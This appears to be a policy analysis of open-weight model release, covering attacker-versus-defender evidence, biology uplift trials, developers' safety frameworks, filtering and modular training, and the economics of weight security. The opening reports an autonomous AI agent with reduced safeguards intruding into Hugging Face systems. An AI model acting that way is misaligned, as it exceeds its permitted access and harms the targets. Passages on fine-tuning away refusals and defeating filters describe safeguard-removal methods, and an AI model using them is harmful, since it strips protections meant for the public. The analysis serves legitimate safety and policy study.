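How large the harms and benefits are depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of a model. A July 2026 incident that Commey recounts partly supports the claim in Microsoft's open letter that defenders need models to match the attackers'. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When its staff tried to use commercial closed models to analyse the attack, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, with GLM 5.2, an open-weights model that they ran themselves.

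The defenders needed a model they controlled, but it did not have to be the most capable one in the world, and an emergency arrangement with a closed provider might have served as well. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own internal tests, in which a research model was running with reduced safeguards, so the attackers were not using an open model.

The argument that models help attackers more than defenders starts with the extra work defenders have to do. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything, and get it installed on every affected machine. A model can speed up the first two steps, but the last often depends on overworked administrators.

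In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents could exploit and repair the same flaws in five software environments. None of the flaws had published solutions. The average repair score was higher in two environments, and the average attack score was higher in three. On a scale from 0 to 1, the open-weights Kimi K3 scored 0.52 for attack and 0.13 for repair. Among closed models, Claude Opus 5 showed a similar gap, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher for repair than for attack. Repair scores were also higher than attack scores in two further environments built around cryptography.

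After an agent's repair had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still succeeded in 92 of 524 later checks. In a separate contest where the attacker could read each repair before trying again, the defender won only 2 of 117 rounds, although a repair that broke the program also counted as a loss.

These results do not support a general claim for either side. Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well, and they scored attack and repair by different criteria, so a higher attack score does not prove that attacking is easier. They also gave both sides the same models, whereas an open release changes who has a model. Game theory does not settle the question either. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the developer's release schedule as the opening move in a contest between an attacker and a defender, but it assumes the defender can observe the attacker's progress perfectly, which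 it admits overstates the defender's strength.

Commey's model is more useful for the question of access. If an actor finds substitutes at a rate λ and the released model is worth q to it, then after t years the release has added q × e^(−λt) to what the actor would have had anyway, so actors who find substitutes faster gain less. Suppose the released model is equally useful to both sides, and finding a substitute would take defenders eight months on average and skilled attackers five years. After one year, the release has added 0.82 of the released model's value for attackers and only 0.22 for defenders. If attackers find substitutes faster, perhaps because they steal models or ignore licences, defenders gain more from the release. Nobody has measured these rates for real attackers and defenders.

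### Whether open models help attackers or defenders in biology

In computing, the same model can find a flaw and help repair it, but biology has no equivalent of a software patch that people can install overnight. Anthropic makes this point in its reply to the open letter, arguing that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If that is right, giving both sides the same model helps the attacker more, and the consistency argument is harder to rebut for biology than for hacking.

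The main counterargument is that someone who wants to make a virus will find materials, equipment and practical skill harder to obtain than knowledge. NTIA stressed these obstacles in 2024. Written tests cannot show how much they matter. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but the test did not involve laboratory work.

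*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

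Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

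The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It makes a very large average effect on a typical task unlikely, but it does not show that the models had no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, or include people with some training, who might make better use of the advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate.

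The participants used only closed models, but the result probably also applies to the open models of the time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weights gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge.

It applies much less well to the models of late 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Part of what looked like a barrier of practical skill was therefore bad advice, and that part is shrinking, since newer models gave more accurate answers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also argue that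 the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with the internet alone. NTIA's finding that models add nothing beyond what the internet provides therefore no longer holds for such tasks. It is uncertain whether it still holds for laboratory work. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

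A developer could not fairly use the 2025 trial to justify publishing a model today. It would need a similar trial that tests current models, has enough participants to detect a moderate effect, and includes some people with laboratory experience.

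## How developers decide whether a dangerous model can be released openly

The state laws and most of the European rules let developers choose whether to publish a model's weights. Most large developers have tied that choice to a safety framework, in which the company promises extra safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. The companies wrote these frameworks mainly for closed models and discuss theft in them at much greater length than open release. The frameworks still tend to rule out publishing the most dangerous models, because most of the promised safeguards stop working once outsiders hold the weights.

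### Thresholds and security in four frameworks

The lowest weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain its "ASL-3" protections, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for ways around the safeguards, and security controls. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the protections are meant to make the models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop people from illicitly obtaining the weights.

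A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few experts able to design new weapons of this kind, and another covers models that could automate AI research. Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need security close to RAND's SL4 at both thresholds. SL4 is meant to stop standard operations by leading state agencies. But Anthropic lists it among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. At the novel weapons threshold, Anthropic itself promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3.

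OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that High triggers security controls in all three areas the company tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

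This version dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that summer that the company was preparing another version. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at Critical, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. For Astra, OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of weights and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

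The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Google says weights need securing because whoever obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards. Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework addressed release more directly, probably because Meta was then publishing its main models. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. If the model would make an otherwise impossible attack possible, Meta would stop developing it.

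| Company | Ability that triggers extra protection | Security then required | Consequence for open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | The security part of ASL-3 | A published copy would lose most of the protections |
| OpenAI | High capability in any tracked area | Security controls | No release until the safeguards hold on a copy that outsiders can modify |
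| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | About SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability | The reason for security applies equally to publishing |
| Meta | Significant help with a catastrophic attack | Protection against theft, with access for a core team only | No release until Meta has reduced the risk |

### How a rule against theft can prevent publication

Anthropic asks developers of models past its lowest weapons threshold for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Read literally, this wording could let a developer escape the requirement by publishing the weights, because a public download is not theft and a downloaded file is arguably not a product surface.

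That reading defeats the requirement's purpose. If a model meets the requirement only because good security keeps thieves from taking its weights, publishing them gives everyone the access that security was meant to prevent, and the model no longer counts as safe. A developer can therefore publish a model consistently with the requirement only if the model would still be safe enough after being stolen. This is the consistency argument from the previous section, and it is strongest here because the threshold covers only extremely dangerous models. The argument does not apply to models below the threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

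OpenAI's rule leads to the same result for a different reason. Monitoring and account closures do not work on a downloaded copy, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests. An open model at the High threshold would therefore need a safeguard that survives modification, and no developer has yet demonstrated one that would withstand a well-funded attacker.

Anthropic's policy also allows the company to justify going ahead partly on the ground that other developers' models already pose similar risks. If it does so, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of proceeding, and get explicit approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from existing models. Anthropic presumably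 had its closed models in mind, but an open developer could use the same procedure for a model no more dangerous than those already public.

The leading Chinese open developers published much less about such decisions in 2025. DeepSeek's September article in *Nature* on its R1 model reported safety tests in which the model was considerably safer with a separate filtering system, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. DeepSeek acknowledged that users could also fine-tune the safeguards away, but it named no level of ability at which it would keep a model closed. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework closer to the American ones, with "yellow line" warnings and "red line" limits, but it does not bind the companies behind the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. American developers compare their own releases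 with these models, so the Chinese companies help set the standard for American releases despite explaining little about their own decisions.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer applying its framework to an open model. The larger model runs on a single AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller on a machine with as little as 16 gigabytes, so hardware costs would deter few people from misusing them.

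Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that refusal rates measure only the published version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. The OpenAI team therefore made its own modified version of gpt-oss before release to find out how dangerous the model could become.

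Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to gather specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which would fall between RAND's OC3 and OC4 classes. They also assumed that the attacker could not train an equally capable model from scratch, since anyone who could would have little need for gpt-oss. OpenAI's staff then took the attacker's role, using the company's own training tools. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with little damage to its other abilities. They also trained it further in biology and hacking, including practice at searching the web. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

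The team's main point of comparison was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds expert scores and the results of the final hacking tests.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with people | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Above the expert score of 20% | Lower | Level with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 |
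| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Below the expert score of 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Below a strong expert's score of 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | No comparison | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
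| Professional-level hacking challenges | No comparison | 3 points lower | No comparison |
| Unaided attacks on simulated networks | No comparison | Both scored 0% | No comparison |

The version of gpt-oss that scored one point above o3 on the practical knowledge test was near-final. When OpenAI tested the release version for the model card, o3 scored highest on that test too.

The extra training helped a good deal in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it could search the web. It helped very little in hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and the fine-tuned one did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Its failures were mostly general ones, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 tries per challenge to reach a 75%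 success rate on the professional set. That many tries might be feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The hacking result has also become the least reliable guide to other models. Developers have since made models much better at long tasks, which was the ability gpt-oss lacked, and thirteen months after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. A developer planning to publish a model today could not cite the gpt-oss result as evidence that fine-tuning adds little to hacking ability.

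### Why OpenAI decided to publish

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on two findings. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that oversees the framework, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity even after the harmful fine-tuning. The company also found that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model already came close.

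The second finding became easier to reach while the work was under way. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which it generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Then Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which proved competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Those releases lowered the marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, and so the marginal risk, because the team neither fine-tuned the rival open models for harm nor gave them the same tools.

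OpenAI also showed a draft of the method to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. In response, it added training data on correcting laboratory protocols and a new test built from protocols that were not online, whose answers a model was less likely to have memorised.

This test was far more demanding than counting refusals, and it provides fairly good evidence that gpt-oss was below High in August 2025. The evidence has three weaknesses. OpenAI inferred the model's danger largely from its position relative to o3, so an error in classifying o3 would carry over to gpt-oss. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try to teach the model the dangerous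 material that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. Because the release is permanent, attackers can go on applying better methods to the same weights for years after the test.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that small marginal risks can add up over a series of releases. They expect that even small open models might reach High if progress continues. A developer using this test would then have to keep such models closed or find safeguards that survive modification.

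### The objection that open models will always stay behind

OpenAI released GPT-5, a more capable closed model, two days after gpt-oss. Later that month, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), the policy researcher Ben Brooks objected to what he saw as an emerging consensus under which companies would publish models behind the frontier and keep the best ones closed. Meta, which had championed open models, had delayed its largest one and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold future models.

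Brooks argues that the strength of the evidence should count as well as the size and probability of a harm. Nobody would restrict electricity or the web because of a speculative danger, and he wants the same standard for AI. Models would be released openly by default and restricted only when they pose an unacceptable risk that society cannot reduce in a less burdensome way. He points out that developers are not the only defence, since banks can block suspicious payments and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers' orders. If open models always trail closed ones, he expects businesses and public agencies to become dependent on a few companies whose systems they cannot inspect or adapt. Developers had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

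His objection is stronger against OpenAI's comparison with other open models than against its High threshold. A company that withheld a model well below High only because it would be the best open model at biology would be treating any improvement as dangerous. If every developer did this, open models could never get better at biology, however useful that would be to legitimate researchers. OpenAI did not face this choice with gpt-oss, because other open models were close to it in biology.

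The High threshold is easier to defend because a developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back, as Brooks himself accepts. If a developer waits unnecessarily, the public loses the model's benefits for some months, but the developer can still publish later. Brooks demands confident evidence before any restriction, which is hardest to provide when a model's abilities are new, because much of the evidence about real misuse will arrive only after the release. His judgement that even the best models gave malicious people negligible advantages also dates from 2025, before models such as Astra.

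Brooks and the companies disagree less about testing than about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. He would accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for a release. In July 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said that test results should be used to decide whether a given open model is riskier. But Anthropic and OpenAI have treated doubt as a reason for more protection. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI classed its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution. Under Brooks's rule, such doubt would favour publishing. How much the public loses by waiting depends on how far behind the open models are, which the next section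 examines.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

A developer whose model fails the test can try to remove the dangerous knowledge instead of keeping the model closed. One way is to prevent the model from learning it. OpenAI made a modest attempt with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction had no visible effect.

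In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data much more thoroughly. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, from scratch. A program first checked every document against a list of terms associated with biological threats. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest, while another version passed some of them to a small AI classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

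The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about biology that might be relevant to weapons. On one type of question they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) from scientific papers, in up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still did worse on the biology questions than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and sometimes after harmless fine-tuning unrelated to biology.

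This does not show that filtering would make a frontier model safe to publish. Each attack took about 17 hours on two AI chips, whereas Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone who can run a hundred can probably run more. They think an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good data. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 creating the datasets and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used, and assembling truly dangerous material would require scarcer expertise.

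The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and did well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. A further safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied documents. The model gives less help to an attacker who must first find the right document, since the attacker could simply read it. The weakness matters more as models become better at searching and combining sources, because a capable model might work out from harmless papers what the filter had removed.

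Filtering training data works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that it can prevent toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn without specialised knowledge. Filtering probably works poorly against hacking too, because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. A filtered model is also less useful to legitimate users such as vaccine researchers, because it lacks the same information for them as it does for terrorists.

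### Training a model with removable parts

Modular training is meant to avoid that drawback. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the software and research company AE Studio, describes a method called GRAM. It confines knowledge of each dangerous subject to a small part of the model, which the developer can later delete.

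The developer first adds a module, a group of extra artificial neurons, for each subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. The training process always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general weights, so most of what the model learns about virology should end up in the module. During training on ordinary text, the process occasionally switches on a random module so that the rest of the model learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module or leave it in place for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, one training run yields sixteen versions of the model.

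To measure how much a version still knew, Roland and colleagues compared its errors with those of an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the same error ÷ its full training.

A ratio of 1 means the version matches the ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a trial with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on subjects whose modules were switched on, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. Roland and colleagues then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data, and the single model took a fifth as much training as the five filtered models it replaced.

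GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, as may well happen with text from the internet. With its modules deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the dangerous subjects, compared with 0.85 for the filtered models (lower is better). GRAM probably did better because a module that has begun to specialise absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. But 0.60 is still far from zero, because general knowledge of language and science also helps a model predict specialised text.

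Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the dangerous modules before an open release. The evidence for this use is more limited than the evidence for filtering. Their simulated attacker fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and they measured how well it predicted text but did not test whether it could help with a real task. The advantage of deleting a module, measured against an ordinary model of the same size, grew with model size. Larger models were still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms, however, according to the researchers' summary of the work. They also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*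 that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

If the method did work at the frontier, a developer could publish the general part of a model and keep only the dangerous modules secret, but a thief would then need to steal only a module. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, each module had about 6% as many parameters as the model. At that ratio, a module from a one-terabyte model would be about 60 gigabytes. Under the illustrative limit of one megabyte a second used earlier, copying it out would take about 17 hours, compared with more than eleven days for the whole model. Some of RAND's SL4 defences depend on the size of the weight file, so protecting the modules would require stricter transfer limits, though on much smaller files.

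### Staged and verified access

Developers can also give some people more access than others without publishing the weights. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too great for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

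An open developer could copy the first stage of this programme by letting defenders use a model for a few months before it publishes the weights. It could not copy the second stage, because the safeguards that made general access acceptable to Anthropic ran on the company's own systems. The restricted period gives the developer of a closed model time to build such safeguards while defenders make repairs. Once a model's weights are published, only the repairs will still offer protection, and Commey's calculation showed that a head start achieves little when defenders are slower than attackers.

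Developers can keep giving verified users special access as long as the model stays closed. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections already allow trusted users to be exempted from the classifiers, so a vetted biologist can ask questions they would otherwise block. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a variant for filtered models, where the developer keeps the dangerous knowledge in a database that the model can consult only for trusted users. Roland and colleagues note that companies now mostly grant access to whole models, so a customer who needs one sensitive ability must either get all of them or settle for a weaker model. Modules would let a developer grant each ability separately.

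These arrangements could meet many legitimate needs for dangerous knowledge, but supporters of open models mainly want to use a model without the developer's permission, keep their data off its servers and inspect the weights, and the arrangements allow none of these. The developer also has to decide whom to trust, which favours large institutions in friendly countries over small laboratories it does not know.

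A developer could go further and give the weights themselves to vetted organisations under contract. Universities and hospitals could then run and modify the model on their own machines. But each recipient would be another place from which someone could steal the weights. Suppose 50 organisations hold copies and each has a 1% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The developer could reduce this risk by requiring every recipient to meet a high security level, but few universities or hospitals could reach SL3, let alone SL4. If a model is dangerous enough to need that much security, sharing its weights widely under contract would probably lead to them eventually becoming public.

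## How much security is worth when open models are months behind

A common objection to guarding closed weights is that anyone will soon be able to download an equally good model. An older version is that spies will steal the weights whatever the developer does. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in an open letter accompanying the release of Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that stealing a model small enough for a thumb drive is fairly easy, and that most technology companies were far from able to prevent it. He concluded that closed development would leave the best models with a few large companies and hostile governments, while start-ups and universities went without. Meta has since changed its practice, and the research group Epoch AI lists its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through a service.

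Zuckerberg's argument depends on how likely theft is. It is most plausible for theft by the top intelligence services, since RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and much less plausible for theft by criminal gangs. The newer objection is that even perfect security protects an advantage only until an open model catches up, so the objection is stronger the sooner that happens.

### How far behind open models are

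Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days earlier.

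The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Someone deciding how well to protect a closed model needs to know how long that model will stay ahead. Fable 5.1 stayed ahead for about 64 days. Nobody knows yet how long Fable 5.2, which led the index on 3 December, will do so. Raschka's method can also make the lag look too short, because the first closed model to pass an open model's score may score well above it.

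Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier leading closed models, and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of recalculations from random samples of the test results. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The choice of definition therefore matters as much as most disagreements between researchers.

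A third approach uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on this measure, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as those the best open models can handle.

### Why the lag varies by task and country

Open models are further behind in some kinds of hacking than in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not carry out a long plan. Even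 so, the lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

In October, Barry compared Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with closed models on Epoch AI's hacking index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The closed leaders had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Barry's longer lag is not good evidence that the gap had widened since the summer, because AISI used different tests.

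Estimates of the lag vary partly because the tests differ. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Epoch AI suggests that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. If so, a closed model keeps its advantage on unfamiliar work for longer than the usual figures imply, and its weights remain worth stealing for longer too.

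The lag also depends heavily on the developer's country. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. This difference reflects what companies choose to publish as well as what they can build, since the leading American developers keep their best models closed while Moonshot and Z.ai publish theirs. The shorter lag matters for security because a criminal can download a model from any country. The longer lag matters to a bank or government agency that will use only American models.

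Most of these estimates count from the day a closed model became public, but its weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but the public had to wait until Fable 5 was released on 9 June. Raschka measured Ergo's 177-day lag from the release of Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would have scored as well, the lag was about 240 days, plus however long Anthropic had held the weights before the announcement.

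### How Kimi K3 changed the debate

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The model came third on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, had shrunk to perhaps 3 to 5 months, from an earlier, debated figure of 6 to 9.

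The release alarmed Washington and Silicon Valley. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the release prompted the industry's open letter in support of open models, and that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs accused of copying American models through distillation.

Kimi K3 was not unusually close to the frontier. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 71 for Llama 3.1, the model Zuckerberg was promoting in 2024. But a three-month lag had become more worrying by 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and an open model three months behind might soon repeat them.

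Kimi K3's rankings also did not refute Amodei's estimate, because the rankings came from general tests and his estimate was about hacking. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 are a better check on it, and they overlap with only the bottom of his range.

### What the lag does to the value of security

A simple formula connects the lag to the value of protecting a model:

value of security = chance of theft × harm per month of hostile possession × months until an open equivalent exists.

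The harm from a theft is whatever the thief can do with the stolen model beyond what existing open models already allow, so it falls to zero once an open equivalent exists. Zuckerberg's argument concerns whether security can prevent the theft, since security is worth nothing against an attacker who will succeed regardless, while the argument from open models concerns how much harm the theft would add.

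Suppose the chance of theft is 10% and a thief with the weights would do $100 million of harm a month until open models catch up. Perfect security is then worth $30 million if the lag is 3 months and $120 million if it is 12. Strong security that only cuts the chance to 2% and costs $50 million, as in the earlier example, prevents $24 million of expected harm with a 3-month lag and $96 million with a 12-month lag. It is worth more than it costs only if the lag is longer than 6.25 months. On these figures, it would not be worth buying if the lag is Raschka's 93 days, but it might be if the lag is Barry's 6 to 7 months.

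The formula assumes that the thief steals the model on the first day, which exaggerates the value of security. If there is instead a 1% chance of theft each month, a longer lag gives the thief more time both to steal the model and to use it. Expected harm without security is then about $4.5 million for a 3-month lag and $72 million, or sixteen times as much, for a 12-month lag.

However, a company can use the same security to protect successive models. A developer that trains a new leading model every three months always has something worth stealing, even if open models always catch up within three months. If the same $50 million protects four such models in a year, and each would otherwise face the original 10% risk, it prevents $24 million of harm per model. The total is $96 million, the same as for one model with a 12-month lag. A short lag therefore makes securing any one model less valuable,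 but a permanent security programme can still be worthwhile.

### When a few months matter more than average

Harm may also be concentrated in particular months. The table uses the same reduction in the chance of theft, from 10% to 2%, and varies only when the harm occurs.

| Harm per month of hostile possession | Harm prevented, 3-month lag | Harm prevented, 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million throughout | $24 million | $96 million |
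| $500 million for three months, then $20 million | $120 million | $134 million |
| None for three months, then $133 million | None | $96 million |

If most of the harm comes early, strong security is easily worth $50 million even with a 3-month lag. This could happen in hacking, where a new model can find flaws that defenders have not yet fixed. A rival state might also value an early copy if it could speed up its own AI research with it, because each improvement would help with the next. The last row applies to a gang that needs three months to set up its computers and plan an operation, by which time it could download an equally good open model.

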